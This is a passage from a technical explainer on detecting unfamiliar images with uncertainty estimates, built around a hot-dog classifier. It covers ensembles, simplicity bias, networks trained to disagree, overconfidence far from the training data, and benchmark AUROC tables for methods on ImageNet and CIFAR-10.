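Suppose five networks have each learned that ketchup means hot dog, and they give the ketchup shoe hot-dog probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98. The mutual information is about 0.002 bits, compared with 0.30 bits in the earlier example, where one of the five networks gave a probability of 0.30.

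Adding networks helps only if some of them learn a different rule. If each network independently has a 90% chance of learning the ketchup rule, all five learn it 59% of the time and all ten learn it 35% of the time. If the chance is 99%, all ten still learn it 90% of the time. The benefit of adding networks therefore depends heavily on how consistently training leads them to the same feature.

Different networks can consistently rely on the same feature and ignore another that also predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of images so that either half was enough to predict the label. One class had a handwritten 0 joined to a photo of a car, and the other had a 1 joined to a photo of a truck. They trained four standard networks on these images, including a later member of the MobileNets family. All four relied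 entirely on the digit. Swapping the car and truck halves at random left the outputs almost unchanged, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the cars and trucks.

Shah and colleagues call this simplicity bias. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one of their artificial datasets, a network used the single simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones that predicted the label equally well. In another, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature could give 100%, but the networks still used the simple one and got about 95%.

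This preference is stronger than in the two-feature classifier, where the maximum-margin rule still gave sausage a small weight. If a network ignores sausage completely, the ketchup shoe and the real hot dog get the same logit.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, averaging independently trained networks helped somewhat, but the ensemble still didn't use any of the complex features. They didn't measure mutual information, but if none of the networks use the truck, it can't make their predictions differ. They also prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, training leaves the weights on the complex feature close to their small random starting values. The networks therefore still differ in these weights, but too little to matter much.

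*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates uncertainty due to randomness in training from uncertainty due to which training sample was drawn. Deep ensembles capture only the first, which appeared to be the larger part in the paper's experiments. Measuring the second as well wouldn't help with the ketchup shoe if the training photos come from a source where every hot dog has ketchup.

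*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) demonstrates a related failure in regression, using a deep ensemble trained on artificial data with one input variable. In a region where the predictions were clearly wrong, the networks shared the same error, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the mismatch appeared as aleatoric uncertainty instead. The paper reports the same problem in a real dataset, and adds that Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles trained on resampled data also have built-in constraints that bias their predictions.

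How much ensemble members agree depends on the type of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that in neural networks that process graphs, such as road maps, independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. The paper describes this as a sharp departure from the usual results in deep learning, so the finding is weak evidence about photo classifiers.

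### When the spurious feature is missing

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found what looks like the opposite result. They sorted the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured one class red, one green and one blue. They then gave an ensemble of three small networks black-and-white zeros, a digit absent from the training data. When colour had matched the label in every training image, mutual information was close to its maximum for most of the zeros in their charts, because each network was nearly certain of a different class. The charts cover only the least confident fifth of the predictions. When the training images had no colour, the networks disagreed completely on only a few zeros.

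However, the zeros lacked colour, the feature the networks relied on, and training had done little to determine their output for a colourless image. The equivalent for the app is a hot dog without ketchup. The ketchup shoe is more like a red zero, which all three networks would probably put confidently in the red class. An ensemble could therefore flag plain hot dogs as unfamiliar and accept ketchup shoes, the opposite of what the app's users need.

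Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that networks could all rely on the same shortcut. Something like this happened when the researchers replaced the full colouring with one coloured pixel in the corner. The networks disagreed less from the start, and when the pixel matched the label in every image, they agreed more as training continued.

There seem to be no published tests of an ensemble's mutual information on spurious OOD images. Zohrabi and colleagues, for example, compare their score with 11 existing ones, and all of them use a single trained network. So the claim that ensembles miss ketchup shoes is an inference from the experiments on simplicity bias. The inference is plausible, but its strength depends on how many spurious features the training photos contain.

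When there are several such features, the networks may not all rely on the same one. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) shows in a simplified model that averaging networks with different spurious features reduces errors, because the networks are less likely to all be wrong at once. The result is about accuracy, but a similar argument applies to disagreement. If one network relies on ketchup, another on the bun and a third on the paper tray, they will disagree about a shoe with ketchup on it.

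### Training networks to disagree

Developers can also make the networks choose different features. In Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, the method is to train one network normally and then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled OOD images. For two classes, the second network minimises

L = (error on the training photos) + α · A

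A = −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities of "hotdog" for an unlabelled photo, A is a penalty averaged over all such photos, and α sets how much disagreement matters. If the first network gives a ketchup shoe 0.98, the penalty for that photo is 3.24 if the second network also gives 0.98, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 0.04 if it gives 0.02.

The four rules from the earlier example show why this can work. Suppose the first network has learned "ketchup", and the unlabelled photos include shoes with ketchup and hot dogs without it. "Both" and "either" each disagree with "ketchup" on only one of these two kinds of photo. "Sausage" disagrees on both, so it has the lowest penalty. The two networks together give the ketchup shoe the full bit of epistemic uncertainty. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two equally predictive yes-or-no features,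 assuming that the unlabelled data cover all the missing combinations evenly.

The tests of the method used images with a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly in training but was random in the test data. The table gives the accuracy of a normally trained network and of the better network in the pair. In the last two columns, the unlabelled images came from a different source than the test images, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks.

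| Training images | Normal training | Trained to disagree, unlabelled test images | Normal training | Trained to disagree, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colour for each label | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digits joined to coats or dresses | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to cars or trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |

The first row's baselines differ because the second test used only five digits. The last row is the most relevant to ordinary photos, and its results depended a lot on which unlabelled images were used. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice can create a new shortcut. If the second network can easily tell the unlabelled images from the training images, it can disagree with the first network on all the unlabelled images without learning any new feature of the objects.

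Training networks to disagree on unlabelled images also reduced their confidence on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles of four networks were trained on half of the CIFAR-10 classes, with the other half as the unlabelled images, and tested on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave many of the test images a probability above 0.9. Most of the probabilities from the networks trained to disagree were below 0.7. These networks were 91.2% accurate on the known classes, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensembles.

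Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, use unlabelled photos that mix familiar and unfamiliar classes. They make several copies of a trained classifier and train each copy further on the original photos with their correct labels, plus the whole unlabelled set with a single arbitrary label. For Not Hotdog, one copy would learn to call all the users' photos "hotdog" and the other would learn to call them "not hotdog".

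Training has to stop early. A copy trained to call everything "not hotdog" learns that label quickly for unfamiliar objects but more slowly for real hot dogs, because the original photos contradict it. If training continued, the copy would memorise the wrong labels for those hot dogs too. When training stops at the right time, the copies agree about familiar photos and disagree about unfamiliar ones.

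When half of a dataset's classes were known and half were new, the method's AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble, and 0.81 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.78. But the unlabelled set contained equal numbers of familiar and new images. A developer would need to collect photos from users before the method could detect anything, and it would work best on the kinds of unfamiliar photo that users had already taken.

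*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains networks to disagree on hard examples from the training set, so it needs no extra images. It reports better detection of several kinds of OOD images for classifiers trained on ImageNet. This could help the app if some of the 3,000 hot dog photos had no ketchup, because those would probably be among the hard examples. If all of them had ketchup, no training photo would show the difference between the rules.

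*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) also describes ordinary ensembles as ineffective against the bias and trains a varied collection of models instead. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that these models share one pretrained encoder, the layers that turn a photo into features. None of the models can use a feature that the encoder has already discarded.

### Less disagreement in larger models

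Larger networks may disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from a simple case in which each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. For example, four networks that give a photo probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.02 have 0.86 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If they are grouped into two pairs, each with one network of each kind, both pairs average 0.5. The disagreement between the pairs is then zero, although the disagreement within each pair is still 0.86 bits.

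The two amounts always add up to the disagreement of the full ensemble:

I(all networks) = I(between groups) + average I(within groups)

As the groups grow, their averages become more alike, so the first term on the right shrinks towards zero. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. The averages of larger groups differed less on photos of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those photos fell. Kirsch considers this modest fall large enough to cancel the advantage that the best methods have over simple baselines.

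Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network resembles one of these groups because it averages the signals of many units. Two wide networks would then agree for the same reason that two large groups do. In a test on MNIST, ensembles of ten networks had lower mutual information when the networks were wider, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, with about the same accuracy. Detection of the clothing still improved slightly, which is possible because AUROC depends only on how the pictures rank. Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath that found detection got markedly worse with width on CIFAR-10.

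These direct measurements come from grouped ensembles and fairly small networks, so they don't show that very large models lose their disagreement. Kirsch tried to recover hidden disagreement from large pretrained vision models. Many such models, like the Not Hotdog network, average each feature map over the whole frame before the final layer. Skipping that step gives a separate prediction for each tile of the picture, and these predictions can serve as an ensemble. Kirsch used them to decide which ImageNet predictions to reject, not to detect unfamiliar photos, and the results were mixed.

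In a photo of a shoe with ketchup on it, the tiles with ketchup would presumably return "hotdog" and the others would not, so the estimate would be high. It would also be high for a photo of a small hot dog on a large table.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

Many networks also become more confident as an input moves away from the training data, and more disagreement doesn't solve this problem. A ReLU unit, the most common kind of unit in image classifiers, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input.

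Now move away from the training data in a straight line. A network has a finite number of units, and each can switch only a limited number of times along the line. Beyond some distance t, none of them switches again, and the logit is

z(t) = a·t + c

where a and c are constants. Unless a is exactly zero, the logit then grows without limit in one direction, and the probability approaches 0 or 1. Hein and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019, and Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument to common uncertainty estimates in 2021.

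For example, the enlarged logit for ketchup on a shoe is 3k − 5, where k is the strength of the ketchup. Suppose the network also has a unit that switches on at strength 4 and counts against "hotdog":

z = 3k − 5 − 4·max(0, k − 4)

The logit rises to 7 at k = 4, falls to 0 at k = 11 and reaches −9 at k = 20. The network is uncertain around k = 11, where its prediction switches from "hotdog" to "not hotdog". At k = 20 it is more confident of "not hotdog" than it ever was of "hotdog", although no training photo had a ketchup strength above 3.

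An ensemble isn't necessarily better. The table is for five networks whose weights for ketchup are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, all with a bias of −5.

| Strength of ketchup on the shoe | Lowest and highest probability of "hotdog" | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 and 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.73 and 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 6 | both above 0.999 | 0.0004 |

The logits spread further apart as the ketchup increases, but the sigmoid compresses them all towards 1. If four networks had positive slopes and one had a negative slope, the epistemic uncertainty would approach 0.72 bits instead. Far from the data, the epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on how many networks have positive slopes and how many have negative ones, not on how far away the input is.

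Pagliardini and colleagues saw this pattern in pairs of networks trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They blended a zero and a one in varying proportions, then continued past the pure zero and the pure one to produce images that were no longer blends. The ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits. Pairs trained to disagree on the other digits stayed uncertain on both sides of that boundary.

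In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods on three artificial two-class datasets. All six gave reasonably accurate probabilities for familiar inputs, but none of the four based on neural networks (two kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network) gave consistently higher uncertainty estimates for OOD inputs. They caution against generalising beyond those datasets.

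They also explain why good probabilities on familiar inputs don't guarantee caution elsewhere. Suppose s of N photos in some region show hot dogs. A simple Bayesian estimate of the chance that the next one does is

p = (s + α) / (N + 2α)

where α sets the strength of the prior. With α = 0, the estimate is correct on average over many repeated samples, but a single hot dog photo is enough to make it 100%. With α = 1, the same photo gives 67%. When there are thousands of photos, the choice hardly matters, so a test on familiar photos can't show which kind of estimate a model makes where it has little data.

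The piecewise-linear argument has limits. Pixel values have a maximum, so no photo can lie arbitrarily far from the training set, and the final linear stretch may begin beyond any possible photo. We can also conclude little from the argument about photos close to the training data, which include most ketchup shoes. It doesn't apply to a Gaussian process output layer, which becomes less certain with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues also proved that bell-curve uncertainty about the weights can keep the probability below 1.

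### No detector for mustard

In the earlier example, mustard had its own input. A real network computes its features from pixels, and training shapes those features only to separate training photos with different labels. If none of those photos contained mustard, nothing in training favored a feature for it.

Suppose that adding mustard to a photo x leaves the feature vector f(x) unchanged. Then

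f(x with mustard) = f(x), so S(x with mustard) = S(x)

for any score S computed from the features. This includes the softmax baseline, the Mahalanobis score, the last-layer Laplace approximation, SNGP, DDU and evidential outputs. A deep ensemble can do better only if at least one of its networks responds to mustard. In practice, some existing filters will probably respond a little, as they did to red ink in the experiments by Anthony and colleagues.

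*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that when detectors based on logits succeed in detecting unfamiliar objects, they do so mainly because familiar features are absent, not because new ones are present. A photo of a theremin activates few of the features a hot dog classifier has learned to detect, so the logits are small.

A network was trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, and its active features were then counted on photos from all ten. Photos from the six known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for photos from the four new classes. The known classes had more active features at all but the lowest thresholds.

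A second experiment tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL, a collection of photos with the outline of each object marked, and held out seven other classes as unfamiliar. They then heavily blurred the object in each photo, but not the background, and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakened when the object was blurred must have depended at least partly on the object.

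They used this to break down the logits of 857 photos from the new classes, comparing each feature's contribution to the top logit with its usual contribution for that class. In the photo with the lowest top logit, the contributions fell short by 7.53 in total. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.23 of this. Features that respond to the object and lower the logit, which is how a classifier might register that something is wrong, accounted for only 0.13. Across all 857 photos, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

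If the score measures missing familiar features, as hypothesized, blurring a known object should make it look new. The AUROC for separating new objects from known ones was already low with sharp photos, at 0.67, and fell to 0.54 when the known objects were blurred.

The reverse case is a hot dog with a strange addition, such as popcorn on top of the ketchup. If the sausage and ketchup are still visible, the logit stays at 5 and the probability at 0.993. If the popcorn hides a third of the ketchup, the logit falls to 2 and the probability to 0.88. A napkin covering the same ketchup would have the same effect. The score therefore depends on how much of the hot dog is hidden, whether or not what hides it is unfamiliar.

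Dietterich and Guyer similarly point out that when a photo contains both a familiar and a new object, the familiar one activates all its usual features, so the new one goes undetected. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. That would help more with a theremin next to a hot dog than with popcorn on top of one.

They expect only modest gains from modelling epistemic uncertainty on top of such features. They think an ensemble has to vary the features themselves to detect much more. They didn't test this, but it fits the results for networks trained to disagree. They also compare the problem to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens in surroundings with only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats became almost blind to lines in the direction they hadn't seen.

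### Attempts to detect new features

One response is to measure how much of a photo the network fails to account for. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, use a B-cos network, a type whose whole calculation for a given photo reduces to a single linear function. The weights of that function, θ(x), have the same shape as the photo and act as an explanation of the output. The novelty score is

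G(x) = 1 − cos(angle between θ(x) and x)

The angle is small if the explanation matches the photo closely, and larger if parts of the photo have no counterpart in the explanation. The method adds this angle to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance to the two nearest training photos. Popcorn on a hot dog could raise G even if it left the features unchanged.

The table compares the AUROC of this combination with those of two earlier detectors. FITYMI relies on familiarity alone, and PatchCore compares small patches of the image with patches from normal images. MVTec, a collection of defects in otherwise normal objects, is the test most similar to a hot dog with a strange addition.

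| Test | FITYMI | PatchCore | Familiarity and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class against the others | 0.991 | 0.672 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 classes against similar CIFAR-100 classes | 0.894 | 0.672 | 0.911 |
| Defects (MVTec) | 0.864 | 0.991 | 0.893 |

Adding the novelty score helped in all three tests, but PatchCore was far better on the defects. A strange patch affects a summary of the whole image less than it affects a patch-by-patch comparison. PatchCore did badly at recognising new kinds of object, though, and comparing patches works best when normal objects look much alike, which hot dogs in users' photos do not.

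Another response is to use features that the network computes but the final layer barely uses for a given class. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that a feature useful for one class often has a weight near zero for another, so it hardly affects the second class's logit. Suppose mustard activates a feature that helps the network recognise bananas. The feature hardly changes the hot dog logit, but its activation is still evidence that the photo is unusual for a hot dog.

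COSTARR therefore joins the feature vector F to a second copy in which each feature is multiplied by its weight for the predicted class, W. It compares the result with the average for that class, C̄:

C = (F, F∘W)

S = λ · ½(1 + cos(angle between C and C̄))

Here λ is the top logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a higher S means a more familiar photo. The method needs no retraining.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar photos in the table come from NINCO, a collection built to exclude ImageNet's classes. The measure is the area under a curve, and it is higher when a detector accepts more known photos with the correct label and rejects more unknown ones. PostMax, the previous best method, divides the top logit by the length of the feature vector.

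| Network | Softmax baseline | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.754 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| ViT-H | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.803 |
| Hiera-H | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.812 |

The gains are consistent but small, and they support the explanation better with ResNet-50 than with Hiera-H. With ResNet-50, the weighted features alone scored 0.365 and the unweighted ones scored 0.681, so the ignored information was clearly valuable. With Hiera-H, the two scored 0.807 and 0.809, and the full method scored only slightly higher.

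These photos all show new objects rather than familiar objects with additions, but the two-feature classifier gives some idea of what to expect for them. We can add a yellow feature to the version with enlarged weights of 1 for sausage and 3 for ketchup. The yellow feature has zero weight for "hotdog" and is inactive in the training hot dogs. A normal hot dog has a similarity of 1 to the class average. Adding mustard that activates the yellow feature at strength 3 lowers the similarity to 0.977 and leaves the logit unchanged.

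The ketchup shoe has a similarity of 0.995, so on this part of the score it counts as more typical of hot dogs than a real hot dog with mustard. The shoe's lower logit would partly offset this. If the mustard activates no feature at all, C stays the same and COSTARR can't detect the mustard either.

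## How well the estimates detect unfamiliar images

On ImageNet, an ordinary network ranks an unfamiliar photo as more uncertain than a familiar one about 78% of the time. With the best uncertainty estimates, this rises to 80 to 83%. Results on CIFAR-10 are better, but the methods that do well there don't always do well on ImageNet.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

These figures come from a benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026 with their software package *probly*. They started with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further with each method. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, whose classes are not in ImageNet but are easy to confuse with ones that are, and from NINCO, a collection checked by hand. The far-OOD images are iNaturalist photos of wildlife and plants, and pictures of textures. For CIFAR-10,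 they trained a smaller network from scratch. The near-OOD images there come from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

The table gives the average AUROC over three runs. Each method uses the epistemic score from the paper that introduced it.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
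| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
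| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

On ImageNet, the standard deviation across runs was 0.006 or less for every method in the table except DDU and the posterior network. Most of the differences are therefore larger than the random variation between runs, but many are too small to matter much. The deep ensemble uses ten networks, but on near-OOD photos it ranks only six more pairs per thousand correctly than a single network does. On far-OOD photos, it ranks 41 more per thousand correctly.

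If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar photos followed bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flagged 5% of familiar photos, the single network would catch about 29% of the far-OOD photos and the ensemble about 36%. If 1% of all photos were unfamiliar, about one in 15 of the ensemble's flags would be correct. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so these figures show only roughly what an AUROC of 0.82 means for someone using the detector.

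The ImageNet ensemble may be at a disadvantage because all ten of its networks started from the same pretrained weights. The CIFAR-10 networks each started from different random weights, and their ensemble gained 0.029 on near-OOD images.

A single network's mutual information is always zero, so its score has to come from something else, probably the entropy or the top probability of its softmax output. This makes it a version of the softmax baseline, and temperature scaling improves it. After training, the developer divides all the logits by one number T:

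p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The developer chooses T so that the probabilities fit a held-out set of familiar photos as well as possible. Changing T never changes the predicted label, but it can change which of two photos looks more familiar. Suppose one photo has a top logit of 4 and one competing logit of 3, while another has a top logit of 4 and ten competing logits of 0. With T = 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.85, so the second photo looks more familiar. With T = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.42, so the first photo looks more familiar.

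With this adjustment, the single network overtook the deep ensemble on near-OOD photos on ImageNet and closed more than half of the gap on far-OOD photos. An ensemble might also benefit from temperature scaling, but the benchmark doesn't include that combination. Temperature scaling wouldn't help Not Hotdog, because the app has only one logit per photo, and dividing every logit by the same number leaves the photos in the same order.

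The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so the difference between the two rows comes only from the scoring formula. The wrapper's formula raised the AUROC by 0.017 on near-OOD ImageNet photos, almost three times the gain from using ten networks instead of one. For a developer who already has an ensemble, the wrapper is probably the first thing to try.

Evidential methods did worse than the single network on both datasets. The posterior network was only slightly better than chance on ImageNet, possibly because of how much it compresses each photo. It reduced photos from 1,000 classes to 16 features before estimating their density, compared with six features for ten classes on CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from its original paper, so more tuning for ImageNet might help.

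A few other methods failed on CIFAR-10. The subensemble had an AUROC of 0.50 on both near- and far-OOD images. Its members differ only in their last layer, and those layers probably all converge to nearly the same one, so their remaining disagreement is noise. The natural posterior network, a later version of the posterior network, scored 0.256 on near-OOD images and 0.220 on far-OOD images. It ranked the unfamiliar image as more familiar in about three quarters of the pairs.

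DDU, which uses only one network, did about as well as the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, but it was almost 0.1 worse than the single-network baseline on near-OOD ImageNet photos. Good results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on larger photos with more classes.

The averages also hide large differences between the test sets. The table gives the ImageNet results for each set separately.

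| Method | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.717 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.799 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.707 | 0.840 | 0.769 | 0.791 |

All three methods did better on NINCO, a near-OOD set, than on either of the far-OOD sets. The "near" and "far" labels for ImageNet reflect how difficult the sets were for earlier detectors, and that order of difficulty evidently doesn't hold for epistemic uncertainty.

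Better detection of unfamiliar photos doesn't always mean better detection of wrong labels. Hofman and colleagues also had each method reject the familiar photos it was most uncertain about, then averaged the accuracy on the remaining photos over all rejection rates. For this test they used total uncertainty where a method provided it. The single network scored 0.927 and the deep ensemble 0.935. The Laplace approximation scored 0.916, lower than the single network, although it was 0.042 better at detecting far-OOD photos. Temperature scaling had a similar effect, scoring 0.914.

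### Which formula to use for disagreement

In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues suggested that different tasks may need different measures of uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) by applying three formulas for epistemic uncertainty to the same sets of predictions. One was mutual information. The other two were based on the Brier score, a squared error, and on the zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels:

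Brier: (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k (p_m(k) − p̄(k))²

Zero-one: (1/M) Σ_m [max_k p_m(k) − p_m(k*)]

Here p_m(k) is the probability that network m gives to label k, p̄(k) is the average over the networks, and k* is the label with the highest average.

Mutual information was the best of the three estimates for OOD detection in every comparison in the 2025 paper. The 2026 benchmark repeated the test on ImageNet, and mutual information again came first with almost every method. The table gives the AUROC of deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, from the 2025 paper, and on ImageNet, from the benchmark.

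| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenery | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.663 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.780 |

The zero-one formula does badly because it gives zero whenever all the networks choose the same label. Suppose five networks assign "hotdog" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 to a photo of a shoe with ketchup on it. They all choose "hotdog", so the zero-one uncertainty is zero, while the mutual information is 0.13 bits. Networks agree on the label for most photos, familiar or not, so most of them tie at zero.

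The Brier formula was almost as good as mutual information on CIFAR-10 but fell behind on ImageNet. The number of classes may explain this. Suppose two networks each assign a probability of 1 to a different label. The mutual information is 1 bit and the Brier uncertainty is 0.5. If each network instead spreads its probability evenly over ten labels, with no overlap between the two sets, the mutual information is still 1 bit because the predictions still don't overlap. But the Brier uncertainty falls to 0.05 because squaring makes small probabilities very small. A classifier with 1,000 classes has many more ways to spread its probability like this than one with ten.

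The choice of formula can also change which method performs better. On NINCO, the Laplace approximation scores higher than the deep ensemble with mutual information (0.870 vs. 0.849) but lower with the Brier formula (0.758 vs. 0.787). Hofman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should specify the formula as explicitly as the method.

Hofman and colleagues caution that mutual information's advantage may depend on the kind of shift. The unfamiliar images in these tests show new kinds of content, and another measure might do better on other shifts, such as blurred images of familiar objects.

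### A classifier of food photos

One test in the 2025 paper is fairly close to the Not Hotdog app's task. Hofman and colleagues used a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had learned to recognise the 101 dishes in the Food-101 collection, including hot dogs. They gave it photos of everyday objects, scenery and house numbers, and measured how well its epistemic uncertainty separated these from photos of food.

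| Unfamiliar images | Dropout, mutual information | Dropout, Brier | Laplace, mutual information | Laplace, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Scenery (Places365) | 0.987 | 0.803 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.971 | 0.785 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Detection with mutual information was nearly perfect, but none of these images resemble plates of food, which makes them easier to detect. The CIFAR-100 and house-number images are also only 32 pixels wide, so they look blurry when enlarged to the network's input size. A detector could score well on them by responding to the blur, regardless of what the images show.

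The paper also doesn't compare these scores with the network's ordinary softmax probabilities, which might have separated food from house numbers just as well with a single prediction. The test shows that a food classifier can flag a street scene as unfamiliar, but the app's harder cases are other foods, such as bratwurst, and hot-dog ingredients on the wrong object.

An ImageNet test in the same paper shows how much the AUROC depends on the choice of unfamiliar images. For a single network using the Laplace approximation, with mutual information as the score, the AUROC was 0.994 for house numbers, 0.935 for CIFAR-100 and 0.811 for scenery. It was 0.789 for ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside ImageNet's classes that its creators chose because an ordinary network was confident about them.

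### Whether the epistemic part responds to unfamiliarity in particular

If the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty works as intended, the epistemic part should separate unfamiliar photos from familiar ones much better than the aleatoric part. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* with an ensemble of 20 ResNet-50 networks. They trained each network from different random starting weights and on a different random resample of ImageNet, which created more sources of difference between the networks than in the *probly* benchmark.

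The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. The objects are familiar and only their appearance is new. A hot dog classifier would face the same kind of shift if someone photographed a cartoon of a hot dog.

The main subject of the paper is missing information, so the researchers covered part of every image with grey. In the ImageNet photos, the mask covered 10%, 50% or 100% of a box around the object. A generative model then filled in the gap in five different ways, and the 20 networks classified each completed picture. This allowed the researchers to split the total entropy into three parts:

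H(q) = E[H(q_z,w)] + E[KL(q_z,w ‖ q_w)] + E[KL(q_w ‖ q)]

Here q_z,w is the prediction of network w for completion z, q_w is that network's average over the completions, and q is the average over both networks and completions. The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty that remains once the whole picture is visible. The middle term, specification uncertainty, measures how much the prediction depends on what is behind the mask. For the foil package from earlier, it would be how much a user could expect to learn by opening the foil. The last term is the epistemic uncertainty, which is the usual mutual information.

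The table gives the AUROC for separating 499 ImageNet-R images from 499 ImageNet photos.

| Score | 10% mask | 50% mask | 100% mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.856 | 0.815 | 0.640 |
| Remaining aleatoric | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.459 |
| Specification | 0.747 | 0.647 | 0.579 |
| Total | 0.862 | 0.805 | 0.487 |

With the two smaller masks, the epistemic and aleatoric parts did almost equally well. Their AUROCs differ by 0.005 and 0.006, less than the standard error of about 0.012 for an AUROC from samples of this size. Someone who only wanted to detect the ImageNet-R images could have used the total entropy without splitting it.

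The epistemic part was clearly better only with the largest mask, where it was still a poor detector. That comparison is also hard to interpret because the masks were placed differently in the two datasets. In the ImageNet photos, the mask hid the whole object. ImageNet-R has no boxes showing where its objects are, so the researchers put squares of the same average size at random positions. Many of the unfamiliar pictures probably still showed part of their object, which would explain why aleatoric uncertainty was slightly higher for the familiar photos.

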